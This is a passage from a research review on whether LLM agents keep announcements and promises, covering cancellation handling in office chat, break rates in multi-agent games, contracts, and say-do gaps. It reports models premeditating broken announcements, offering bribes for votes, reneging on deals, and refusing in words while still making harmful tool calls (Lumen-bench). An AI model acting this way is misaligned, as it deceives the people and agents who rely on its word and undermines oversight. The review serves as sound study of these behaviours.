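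The cancellation may come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or, in some episodes, a bot. Wei and colleagues call the authority to release a promise "standing". By default, only Alice and her delegate have it, though the operator's policy may extend it to others. A manager's rank alone is not enough, because the assistant made the promise to Alice. If someone without standing cancels, the assistant should check with Alice or keep its promise.

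An agent can make two opposite errors. It can carry out a promise after Alice has released the agent from it, which Wei and colleagues call an override, or it can drop the promise because someone with no standing to release it says it can. In Singh's life cycle, an agent that makes the second error has cancelled its own commitment at a bystander's suggestion, rather than been released from it. Measuring only one error would be misleading, since an agent that never drops a promise avoids the second completely.

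Wei and colleagues used a quarter of the experiment's 1,440 scripted episodes to tune their prompts and the rest to test six models. Half of the episodes included a policy paragraph stating that only the requester or someone they name can cancel a request, that managers do not automatically have this right, and that the assistant should otherwise check with the requester. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

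| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise, without checking, for someone without standing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% |

The manager counts as someone without standing only in the second figure, because a manager's right to cancel a subordinate's request is debatable without a policy. Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama did this in 64% of runs without the policy, so its high rate in the last column mostly reflects forgetting rather than obedience.

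The two Qwen models show the contrast most clearly. After the creditor cancelled directly, the 9B model still carried out the promised action in 69% of runs without the policy, while the 27B model never did. In one transcript, the 9B model replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and booked the room a few turns later. The 27B model remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the policy, it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague cancelled directly and in 97% when the manager did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the corresponding rates were 83% and 100%.

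Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at keeping track of a promise, but that size does not by itself enable them to identify who can release it. The Qwen comparison alone is weak evidence for an effect of size, since the two models also differ in version, numerical precision and server. A test that switched on step-by-step reasoning in a single model is more persuasive. Without the policy, reasoning lowered Gemma's override rate from 53% to 9%. But its rate of unauthorised dropping, after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 46%.

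Most models were equally credulous when Alice cancelled her request and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Without the policy, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%.

### Stating the rule and keeping a ledger

The policy worked well for models whose problem was deference. Wei and colleagues also scored whether the assistant did everything right, including telling Alice when her delegate had cancelled. On this strict measure, the policy raised Qwen3.8 27B from 35% to 63% and GPT-6.1 Sol from 50% to 81%. Gemma and Qwen3.5 9B, which often lost track of cancellations, also scored higher with the policy, but their override rates fell by only 10 and 5 points. GPT-6 Luna's override rate rose.

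To find out what those models lacked, the researchers showed them an accurate record of the promise after every message. When the record listed only the open commitment, its creditor and any delegate, most models dropped commitments without authorisation less often, but Gemma's override rate rose from 53% to 74%. This record still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the record also showed that someone with standing had released the promise, Gemma's rate fell to 32%, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 37% to 3%.

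A real deployment has no perfect record, so Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger to maintain. The models used one tool to add a promise and its creditor, and another to change a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold. They could also use the second tool to note who had caused the change. The ledger appeared in the prompt after each new message. The experimenters wrote only the entry for the original promise.

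Without the policy, the ledger almost eliminated overrides in four of the five models. Overrides fell from 67% to 6% in Qwen3.5 9B and from 53% to 4% in Gemma. But the models also recorded releases by people without standing, in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those entries. Qwen3.5 9B's rate of unauthorised dropping, again after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 9% to 67%.

The ledger and the policy worked best together, as the strict scores show:

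| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

All five models scored higher with both the policy and the ledger than with the policy alone, but only GPT-6 Luna's gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The result makes sense in terms of a commitment's life cycle, because the policy determines which messages count as a release and the ledger keeps a record of any release. Real teams would be harder than these scripted channels, in which only the creditor answered the assistant's questions.

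### Whether a model can promise at all

A sceptic could object that language models do not make promises, even if they manage a ledger well. On this view, a promise expresses an intention that lasts until the promisor acts, and a model has no such intention because it pursues no goal between calls. Its next output depends on the text in its prompt, so if the harness removes the earlier message, the supposed intention may disappear entirely. The 9B model that acknowledged a cancellation and booked the room anyway seems to fit this description.

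The sceptic can add that a promisor must be answerable for failure. A person who breaks a promise can apologise, pay compensation or lose the trust of others, and usually cares about all three. A model that has finished its run can do none of this, so even if its message looks like a promise, the receiver has nobody to hold to it.

Singh, writing before language-model agents existed, argues that a commitment is a public relation that can exist whatever the parties believe or intend. For example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a commitment to every ticket holder, although it cannot have the goal of getting all of them on board. Ticket holders who are left behind can complain without knowing what the airline believed or intended.

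Singh also points out a problem with defining commitments by shared beliefs. Suppose a commitment required A and B to believe in it, to believe that the other believes in it, and so on without end. A could not be sure its message had arrived until B confirmed it, B could not be sure the confirmation had arrived, and further messages would always leave the same doubt about the last one. Under such a definition, agents that communicate by messages with unpredictable delays could hardly ever have commitments, even if they had minds.

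Accountability does not require the model itself to be the debtor. Singh's agents can be organisations, which enter into contracts as a single party although many individuals act for them. The rules of a marketplace could likewise make a company the debtor for its purchasing agent's promises, and penalise the company if the agent breaks them.

This seems right as an account of what a promise is, but only where such rules exist. If two agents meet in an open channel with no rule about who is accountable for them, the sceptic's second objection still applies. The reply also doesn't settle how likely the agent is to keep its word. Singh accepts that a commitment is more likely to be effective if a competent debtor also has the corresponding goal, so an agent's inner workings still matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

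A ledger outside the model can supply some of the persistence that the sceptic finds missing. Its entries last between calls and reappear in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember the promise, but it still has to act on what it reads. Llama recorded 97% of valid releases in its ledger, yet still carried out 24% of the promises that someone with standing had released it from.

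## How often agents do what they announced

The simplest measure of whether an agent does what it announced is its break rate, the share of decisions in which its action differs from its announcement. An agent that announces the cheap dish in ten rounds of the dinner game and orders the expensive one in seven of them has a break rate of 70%.

The break rate can mislead on its own. Suppose two people want to meet, and at the same moment one announces the station and the other the café. If the first person then goes to the café, that counts as a broken announcement, although the two would have missed each other if both had kept their word. Interpreting a break rate also requires knowing what the agent would have lost by keeping its announcement and how breaking it affected everyone else.

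### Every possible announcement in six games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues measured how often nine models acted differently from what the prompt said they had announced. They used six games for three to five players, in which each player chooses once.

| Game | Choices | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Joy from the dish minus an equal share of the bill |
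| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteers; for the rest, 1 if someone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | 0 for staying; for going, 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The player's own catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds 3 fish per player |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pot |
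| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group minus 2 times the player's own |

The researchers asked one model at a time for a decision, under every combination of its own assigned announcement and the others'. In the three-player Diner's Dilemma, for example, the model has announced either the cheap or the expensive meal, and none, one or both of the others have announced the cheap one, which makes six situations. Across all games and group sizes, each model faced about 750 situations. It answered five times in each, and its most common answer counted as its decision.

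The average break rate was 56.6%, and it hardly changed with the size of the group.

| Model | Break rate | Situations with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 45.4% |
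| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 22.2% |

Qwen3-30B broke its announcements least often but was also the least consistent. When a model is this inconsistent, counting only the most common of five answers can miss many broken announcements.

### Who gains from a broken announcement

Shi and colleagues measured the incentive to break an announcement as the best payoff the agent could get by choosing freely, minus its payoff from keeping its word, assuming that everyone else keeps theirs:

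$$\Gamma_i(a^{\text{pub}}) = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a^{\text{pub}}_{-i}) - u_i(a^{\text{pub}}),$$

where $a^{\text{pub}}$ is the full set of announcements and $a^{\text{pub}}_{-i}$ is the set without agent $i$'s own. For five diners who have all announced the cheap dish, the incentive is $6.8 - 3 = 3.8$, the gain from switching worked out earlier. A diner who has announced the expensive dish has an incentive of zero, because no other order would pay more.

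The assumption that the others keep their word matters more in some games than in others. In the dinner game, an agent gains the same amount by breaking its word whatever the others do. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that has offered to volunteer gains 1 by backing out if another agent that offered follows through, but loses 5 if that agent backs out too.

The incentive leaves out the other players, so Shi and colleagues also sorted broken announcements into four classes. They measured the group's outcome differently in each game, for example by the size of the bill or whether the lake survives.

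| Class | The agent's own payoff | The group's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Stays the same or improves |
| Selfish | Rises | Gets worse |
| Altruistic | Stays the same or falls | Improves |
| Sabotaging | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or gets worse |

Suppose, for example, that three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The first has announced a catch of 2 and the other two have announced 4 each, so if all three keep their word, they take 10 fish and get nothing. If the first player catches 1 instead, the deviation is win-win, because the lake survives and that player gets 1 fish while the others get 4 each. Catching 0 would be altruistic, because it also saves the lake but earns the first player nothing.

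The "sabotaging" class includes gambles and mistakes as well as malicious deviations. For example, an agent that offered to volunteer may back out, hoping another agent will step in. This counts as sabotage if no other agent has announced that it will volunteer.

Some games do not allow every class of deviation. In the diner game, for instance, an agent cannot raise its own payoff without raising the shared bill, so the absence of win-win deviations there is not evidence of restraint. Shi and colleagues therefore calculated the rate for each class only over situations in which that class was possible. The models made win-win deviations in 72.9% of the situations that allowed them, selfish ones in 38.4%, altruistic ones in 27.7% and sabotaging ones in 19.3%.

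Shi and colleagues conclude from the gap between 72.9% and 38.4% that most models are more willing to break their word when it harms nobody than to free-ride on others. Their results for individual games make this doubtful. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable deviation is selfish. The rates for these two games imply that the models deviated selfishly in about 76% and 66% of the situations where they could, close to the win-win rate of 72.9%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one.

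The overall selfish rate is lower partly because it also covers games like Weakest Link. Suppose an agent in that game has announced an effort of 5, and the lowest effort among the others is 2. Keeping its word gives it $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 5 = -4$. An effort of 2 gives it 2 and harms nobody. An effort of 1 gives it 1, which is still more than −4 but lowers everyone's reward, so the situation counts as a selfish opportunity. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would choose 2, which would lower the selfish rate without the agent giving up any payoff.

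### Do these models break promises?

The models' break rate of 56.6% is lower than the 66.7% expected of an agent that ignores its own announcements, so it does not show that the models prefer breaking their word to keeping it. Since the researchers paired each possible announcement with every pattern of announcements by the others, such an agent would match its own announcement only by chance. With $k$ actions to choose from, its break rate would be $1 - 1/k$, which is 50% in the three games with two actions and 83.3% in the three games with six, giving the average of 66.7%.

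This is exactly GPT-5-mini's average, and its rates were 50% in every two-action game and 83% in every six-action game. The simplest explanation is that it chose its action from the rules and the others' announcements, and ignored its own. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 nearly matched this pattern. The average for all nine models is about 10 points below GPT-5-mini's, so most of them gave their own announcements a little weight.

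Announcing an action could even make a model less likely to take it. In the El Farol game with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement every time, while a model that ignored its announcement would have done so half the time. In three-player games, half of these reversals were win-win and half were sabotaging, so the model was not simply choosing the action with the best payoff.

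Many of the announcements were also ones that no sensible agent would make or keep. In Weakest Link, the model might learn that it had announced an effort of 5 while another player had announced 0. Keeping this announcement lowers the model's payoff by 10 points and helps nobody. In about 80% of the Weakest Link situations, Qwen3-30B, the model with the lowest break rate, kept its word even though breaking it would have raised its payoff without harming the group. It may simply have copied the number in its prompt, so its low break rate doesn't show that it is the most trustworthy of the nine models.

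By contrast, a model that follows the instruction to maximise the final payout should break any announcement with a positive $\Gamma$, and no rule mentioned keeping one's word. The model had only read that it had made an announcement. It had promised nothing to anyone, and it never dealt with another agent that might have relied on the announcement.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would have the same opportunities to deviate, which makes the comparison between models fairer. If the models had written their own, a cautious model that announced only its dominant action would have had a break rate near zero simply because it had no incentive to deviate. Comparing it with a model that made generous promises would confuse how the models communicate with how willing they are to deviate.

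The study also argues, less convincingly, that models which break assigned commitments would probably break their own. But a model that can choose its announcement may choose one it intends to keep, and its own earlier message may influence it more than a line written by the experimenters. The study therefore shows that these models give an assigned announcement little weight when the prompt asks for the highest payout, but another experiment is needed to find out whether they break promises they made themselves.

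### Letting agents write their own announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used the same six games but had the agents write the announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds together, and every agent in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. (They also tested groups that mixed models.) Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down which action it plans to take, what it will announce and how it might react to the others.
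2. The agents announce their actions one after another. Each one sees the earlier announcements and its own private plan.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements, along with its own plan and message, and chooses its final action.

After each round, the agents learned what everyone had announced, done and earned. They then rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and added a short comment, which appeared in their prompts when they planned the next round.

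The table shows the average break rate over ten rounds. Each figure comes from 1,000 decisions, made by 20 groups of five agents over those ten rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
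| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

These models break their own announcements, in some cases nearly always. In the dinner game and several others, the model's private plan usually already named a different action from the one it announced. Each of the three models' break rates varied from game to game. Llama was the most reliable of the three in the fishing game and the least reliable in the other five.

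The incentives explain part of this pattern. Break rates were lowest in Weakest Link, where an announcement of high effort is self-committing. If the other four choose an effort of 5, an agent gets a payoff of 5 by matching them and only 4 by choosing 4. The Claude agents kept every announcement in this game and got the highest possible payoff in every round. The incentives cannot explain the differences between models in the dinner game, since all three faced the same payoffs and read the same prompts.

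The order of play also causes some broken announcements. An agent that announces first cannot know what the others will say, so it may have good reason to change its mind after hearing them. This can backfire in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because if everyone offers to volunteer, each agent has a reason to leave the task to somebody else. In the first round, nobody volunteered in any of the 20 groups of Llama agents, and every agent lost 5 points. The agents broke 98% of their announcements, so nearly all of them must have offered to volunteer and then backed out.

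The prompts may have raised the rates. They again instructed the agents to maximise their payout, and in the private planning stage the agents had to state separately what they would do and what they would say. At the final stage, they read that their "ACTUAL" choice was private and would determine their real payoff. This wording makes it seem normal to say one thing and do another. The Claude agents' record in Weakest Link shows that it did not make such a mismatch inevitable, but more neutral wording could well produce lower rates.

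### How the rates changed over ten rounds

The first round is the fairest comparison with the one-shot study, because the agents haven't yet seen any results. Averaged over the three models and six games, the break rate was 70% in the first round and 44% in the tenth. Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time behind this fall, with an example of each below.

| Time course | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
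|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly high | Llama in El Farol Bar | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Rapid fall | Claude in Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Gradual fall | Claude in Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Rise | GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

One exception is Llama in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Its rate fell from 98% to 41% in the second round, after agents had seen what happens if nobody volunteers, and then rose to 70%.

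A break rate may fall because agents start keeping to their announcements or because they start announcing what they were already going to do. Payoffs in Public Goods help to distinguish these explanations. Each token an agent gives costs it 1 and adds 1.5 to the group's total, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's break rate in this game fell from 97% to 5%, but its average payoff in the tenth round was only 5.03. Its agents were still giving almost nothing, but they had stopped announcing contributions they didn't intend to make. Claude's agents also became more honest, but they gave more as well. Their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means that their average contribution rose from nothing to about 2 of their 5 tokens.

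Honest announcements of selfish behaviour still have some value, because they let other agents plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents all announced the cheap dish in the first round and all ordered the expensive one. From the second round on, they mostly announced the expensive dish truthfully. Their payoff stayed at 2, but the trust they reported in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92.

### Announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one

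The dinner game also shows how little a break rate can reveal about the outcome.

| Model | Break rate | Usual announcement | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Expensive | Cheap | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive, after the first round | Expensive | 2.00 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and ended up in the bad equilibrium. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and came within 0.01 points of the best result that everyone can share. The Claude agents did what they announced far more often than the Llama agents, but earned a third less.

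Under the one-shot study's classification, the Llama agents' deviations were altruistic, because ordering the cheap dish lowers the bill but leaves the diner worse off. An older Llama model also deviated altruistically in that study. When the prompt stated that Llama-3.3-70B had announced the expensive dish, it always ordered the cheap one, and it usually ordered the cheap dish after announcing that dish too. This suggests that it preferred the cheap dish regardless of its announcement, perhaps because it misjudged the payoffs.

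It is less clear why Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing the expensive dish. Its agents were very unlikely to be trying to win one another's trust, since their average trust rating was 1.07, where 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie. They kept rating one another as untrustworthy even though they received nearly the best shared payoff in every round.

The same model, Llama, had the opposite outcome in the El Farol game, with a break rate of 98.6% and an average payoff of 0.01. Staying home gives a payoff of 0, so its agents must have announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home almost every time. Two of the five could have earned 10 each by going.

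Agents with break rates this high can still be predictable. If an agent has only two actions and breaks 98.4% of its announcements, a listener that knows this can expect the opposite of what the agent says and will almost always be right. Farrell and Rabin's "swordfish" would work the same way, because the listener only needs to know the code. A listener that takes the words at face value would do badly, however, and a newcomer would have no way to know that "expensive" means "cheap". If the two announcements are equally likely, a break rate of 50% is the least useful to a listener that knows the rate.

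### Contracts and deals

In these games, an agent loses only points by keeping its word and violates no rule by breaking it. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) put moral reasons for cooperation into the prompt in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. Their test, MoralSim, embeds the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in business stories. In one story, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, so underreporting breaks the contract. In the other two, an agent can gain by violating its users' privacy or by using a production process that harms the environment.

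MoralSim's agents exchange no messages, and the contract exists only in the prompt, so it is an assigned commitment, much like the announcements in the one-shot study. MoralSim's prompts, unlike that study's, do not give the agent an explicit goal. Each agent played against an opponent that always cooperated or always defected, and could see the opponent's choice after every round.

All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories than in a neutral version of the same games. The average rose from about 17% to 41%, and individual models ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The high rates of defection suggest that an instruction to maximise payoff isn't the only reason models defect when defecting gives them a higher payoff, although the stories themselves describe profits and competition. But the rise in cooperation suggests that models also respond to moral content,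 which the bare games leave out.

These averages combine all three stories, so they don't measure how often agents break a contract. They also include games against an opponent that always defects. In the contract story, such an opponent has already broken the agreement, and many people would then feel free to stop honouring it.

Agents can also make their own deals. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes games with a hierarchy, in which agents can send private messages offering a reward for a vote. Claude agents made 19.6 such offers per 100 agent-rounds, Qwen agents made 19.2, and GPT-4o agents made 0.5. Agents often failed to keep their side of a deal, but Claude agents kept theirs more often than Qwen agents did.

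### Professed commitments and later violations

An office assistant has rules but usually no payoff table, and its operator may ask whether it will follow the rules. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, compared models' answers to such a question with what the models then did. They mainly wanted to know whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model, and they tested three open-weight models from 2026: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

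Each run had three turns. The researchers first asked how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then presented a case from a regulated field with several possible decisions, some of which complied with the rules. Many cases included pressure, such as urgency or a manager's demand. Finally, they challenged the agent's decision and recorded whether it still complied. A separate model rated the strength of the first answer from 1 to 5 and judged the final decision.

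In all 5,760 runs, the agent professed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules, with a score of 4 or 5. In the standard set-up, GLM still ended 6.2% of runs with a violation, DeepSeek 5.5% and Gemma 2.9%. Kang and colleagues call this mismatch the say-do gap. It equals the violation rate here because no agent professed a weaker commitment.

Professed commitment therefore did not help distinguish reliable agents from less reliable ones. The standard set-up described the agent as a careful assistant and included notes of three occasions when it had resisted pressure. Without this text, Gemma broke the rules in 8.8% of runs, three times as often as with it, but professed just as strong a commitment.

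These violation rates are far below the break rates in the games, but the two are not directly comparable. An agent in this experiment gained nothing by breaking a rule, the rules stayed in its prompt, and the standard set-up described them as non-negotiable. The agent's statement was also much less specific than "I will order the cheap dish", because it didn't yet know which decision it would face. The experiment also doesn't show whether stating a commitment helped the agents comply, since every run began with the same question.

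Agents also sometimes refuse a request in words but act on it anyway. *Lumen-bench* (2026) covers 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call after a potentially harmful request. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in its text but still made the call. Someone reading only the text would have thought these cases were safe. The rate of such mismatches was 50% for Llama-4-Scout but about 1% or less for several other models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls after these requests, so no mismatch was possible.

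Models seem to be more accurate about actions they have already taken. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of bank agents, an automatic check found that only 0.1% of episodes contained an explicit claim to have completed an action that the agent had not taken. A model can copy the result of a tool call from its prompt when it reports a finished action, but it has no result to copy when it announces a future one. This finding may not carry over to programming agents, whose reports often cover many steps at once.

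### Newer models

The two studies of announcements in games used models from early 2026 or before. Evidence on later models comes mostly from other kinds of test. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 between August and October 2026. Two agents running on the same model read how a previous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly ended. Each decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next action.

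The agents' conciliatory words often did not match their actions. Mistral's agents apologised after the other side had exploited them, then defected even when the other side cooperated. Claude's agents apologised even when both sides had cooperated.

In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation to its apology by taking on part of the other agent's penalty. After one side had defected, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not. Offering compensation thus didn't guarantee that the sender would cooperate or that the other agent would cooperate in return.

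An apology doesn't necessarily announce an action, so cooperation after an apology is a looser measure of follow-through than a break rate. The game also ended after the next choice, so the agents had no later rounds in which to benefit from repairing the relationship. The office-chat experiment of Wei and colleagues included GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it mainly tested how they handle cancellations. No break rates for GPT-6 models in games with announcements appear to be public yet. The older results are a poor guide to what those rates would be, because the same model's break rate could range from 10% to 99% depending on the game.

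## Deceit, change of mind and forgetting

A break rate measures how often an agent's action differs from its announcement, but not why. Suppose an agent playing a diner announces that it will order the cheap dish, then orders the expensive one. It may have planned this all along, which is deceit. It may have meant what it said and changed its mind after hearing the others. It may have forgotten the announcement by the time it ordered. Or it may have had the announcement in front of it and ignored it, which can be called disregard.

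The other diners see the same message and the same bill in all four cases. To tell the causes apart, a researcher needs either a record of what the agent intended or an experiment that changes one condition at a time.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The agent intended a different action when it made the announcement, and misleads more often when misleading pays | Make it costly to break an announcement |
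| Change of mind | The agent intended what it announced, and its action depends on what it heard afterwards | Let agents correct their announcements before anyone acts |
| Forgetting | A reminder just before the action makes the agent keep its word | Keep a record and show it when the action is due |
| Disregard | The agent acts the same way whatever it announced, even with a reminder | State in the rules that announcements count |

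The wrong remedy may do nothing. A reminder won't stop an agent that is lying, and a penalty won't help one that has forgotten both the promise and the penalty. (Empty promises are a separate problem, because the agent could never have kept them.)

### What agents write when they break an announcement

In the one-shot study, Shi and colleagues asked each model for an action and brief reasoning. Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and scored how aware the agent seemed of what it was doing.

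| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | The announcement, but not the departure from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | The departure, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Explicit words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Strategic reasoning, for example that the action is private | 11.5% |

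Shi and colleagues conclude that most models usually break promises without verbalised awareness. This is right only if the middle score, 3, counts as a lack of awareness. Scores of 1 to 3 make up a majority for all nine models, but scores of 1 and 2 do so for only four. An agent with a score of 3 writes that it is reconsidering, so it has presumably noticed the change. A fairer summary is that the models seldom described what they did as breaking their word, but showed some awareness of it in 46% of cases.

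| Model | Scores 1–2 | Score 3 | Scores 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 56% | 28% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 41% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 39% | 40% |

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation here, because the prompt stated the announcement just before asking for the action. Disregard fits GPT-5-mini's behavior well. It broke its announcements as often as an agent that ignored them would, and its reasoning did not mention them in 83% of the cases where it broke them. Gemini 3 Flash had similar break rates, but its reasoning showed some awareness of the change in 58% of cases, so an agent can notice its announcement and still give it no weight.

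Some published examples suggest treating the scores with caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a 5 for writing, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more." But the experimenters had chosen that announcement, so the model made up a motive for a decision it hadn't made. In another example, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish and concluded that 0 was optimal, but its recorded action was 5. That looks like a slip in the output or a recording error, and the scale has no category for either.

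### Comparing the plan with the announcement

In *When Agents Lie*, the repeated-game study, each agent wrote a private plan before it made its announcement. Shi and colleagues could therefore calculate a premeditation rate, the share of broken announcements in which the plan already differed from what the agent announced:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\text{decisions where action} \neq \text{announcement and announcement} \neq \text{plan}}{\text{decisions where action} \neq \text{announcement}}.$$

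Take one diner who announces the cheap dish, and suppose the other four all order it. There are four possible combinations of plan and action:

| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Diner's payoff | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | 6.8 | Premeditated break |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | 6.8 | Impulsive break |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | 3.0 | Kept, although the plan differed |
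| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | 3.0 | Honest throughout |

If a diner broke its word four times, three times as in the top row and once as in the second, its premeditation rate would be 75%. The calculation excludes announcements that the diner kept.

Across all games and models, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated, but the rate varied widely. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts of each combination in groups where all agents ran on the same model.

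| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | >99% | 98% | >99% |
| Public Goods | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Weakest Link | 76% | No breaks | 75% |
| El Farol Bar | 32% | 74% | 100% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 54% | 89% | 28% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4.5% | 44% | 87% |

The premeditation rate was above 90% in the three conditions where agents broke nearly every announcement: the dinner game for GPT-5.2 and Llama, and the El Farol game for Llama. The rates are less exact in the three games with six actions, where an agent can take an action that matches neither its plan nor its announcement. The formula counts such cases as premeditated, although the accompanying text excludes them.

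### When the plan is a poor guide

GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the main exception. In 27.9% of all decisions, it planned one action, announced it, and then did the other. It seems to have changed its mind after hearing the other agents' offers.

This can do as much damage as deceit. The average payoff of −0.73 implies that nobody volunteered in 15% to 26% of rounds, and each time all five agents lost 5 points. A penalty for lying would not solve the problem if each agent meant its offer when it made it. A second round of announcements, or a rule that settles who volunteers when several offer, would address it more directly.

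A plan that differs from the announcement isn't always a sign of deceit either. GPT-5.2 announced something other than its plan in 19.7% of decisions in this game, and in nearly all of these (18.4% of all decisions) it then did what it had announced. The agents spoke in turn, so it had probably updated its plan after hearing earlier speakers. Overall, its public announcement predicted its action better than its private plan did, matching it in 70.8% of decisions compared with 53.7%.

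The order of speaking also raises a doubt about the impulsive breaks. Shi and colleagues tested groups in which one GPT-5.2 agent announced last, after four Claude agents. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agent broke 43% of its announcements, and only 9% of those breaks counted as premeditated. It had received all the other announcements before making its own, so no later message could have changed its mind.

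The model may have decided to back out after hearing the others, announced that it would volunteer anyway, and never written down the new intention. That would be deceit, but the premeditation rate would not count it because the only written plan came earlier. Or the model may simply have answered the same question differently the second time. Asking for another private plan immediately before the announcement would help distinguish these cases.

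### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The one-shot study suggests that models often break announcements without mentioning them, and the repeated-game study suggests that models usually plan to break them, but the two findings are compatible.

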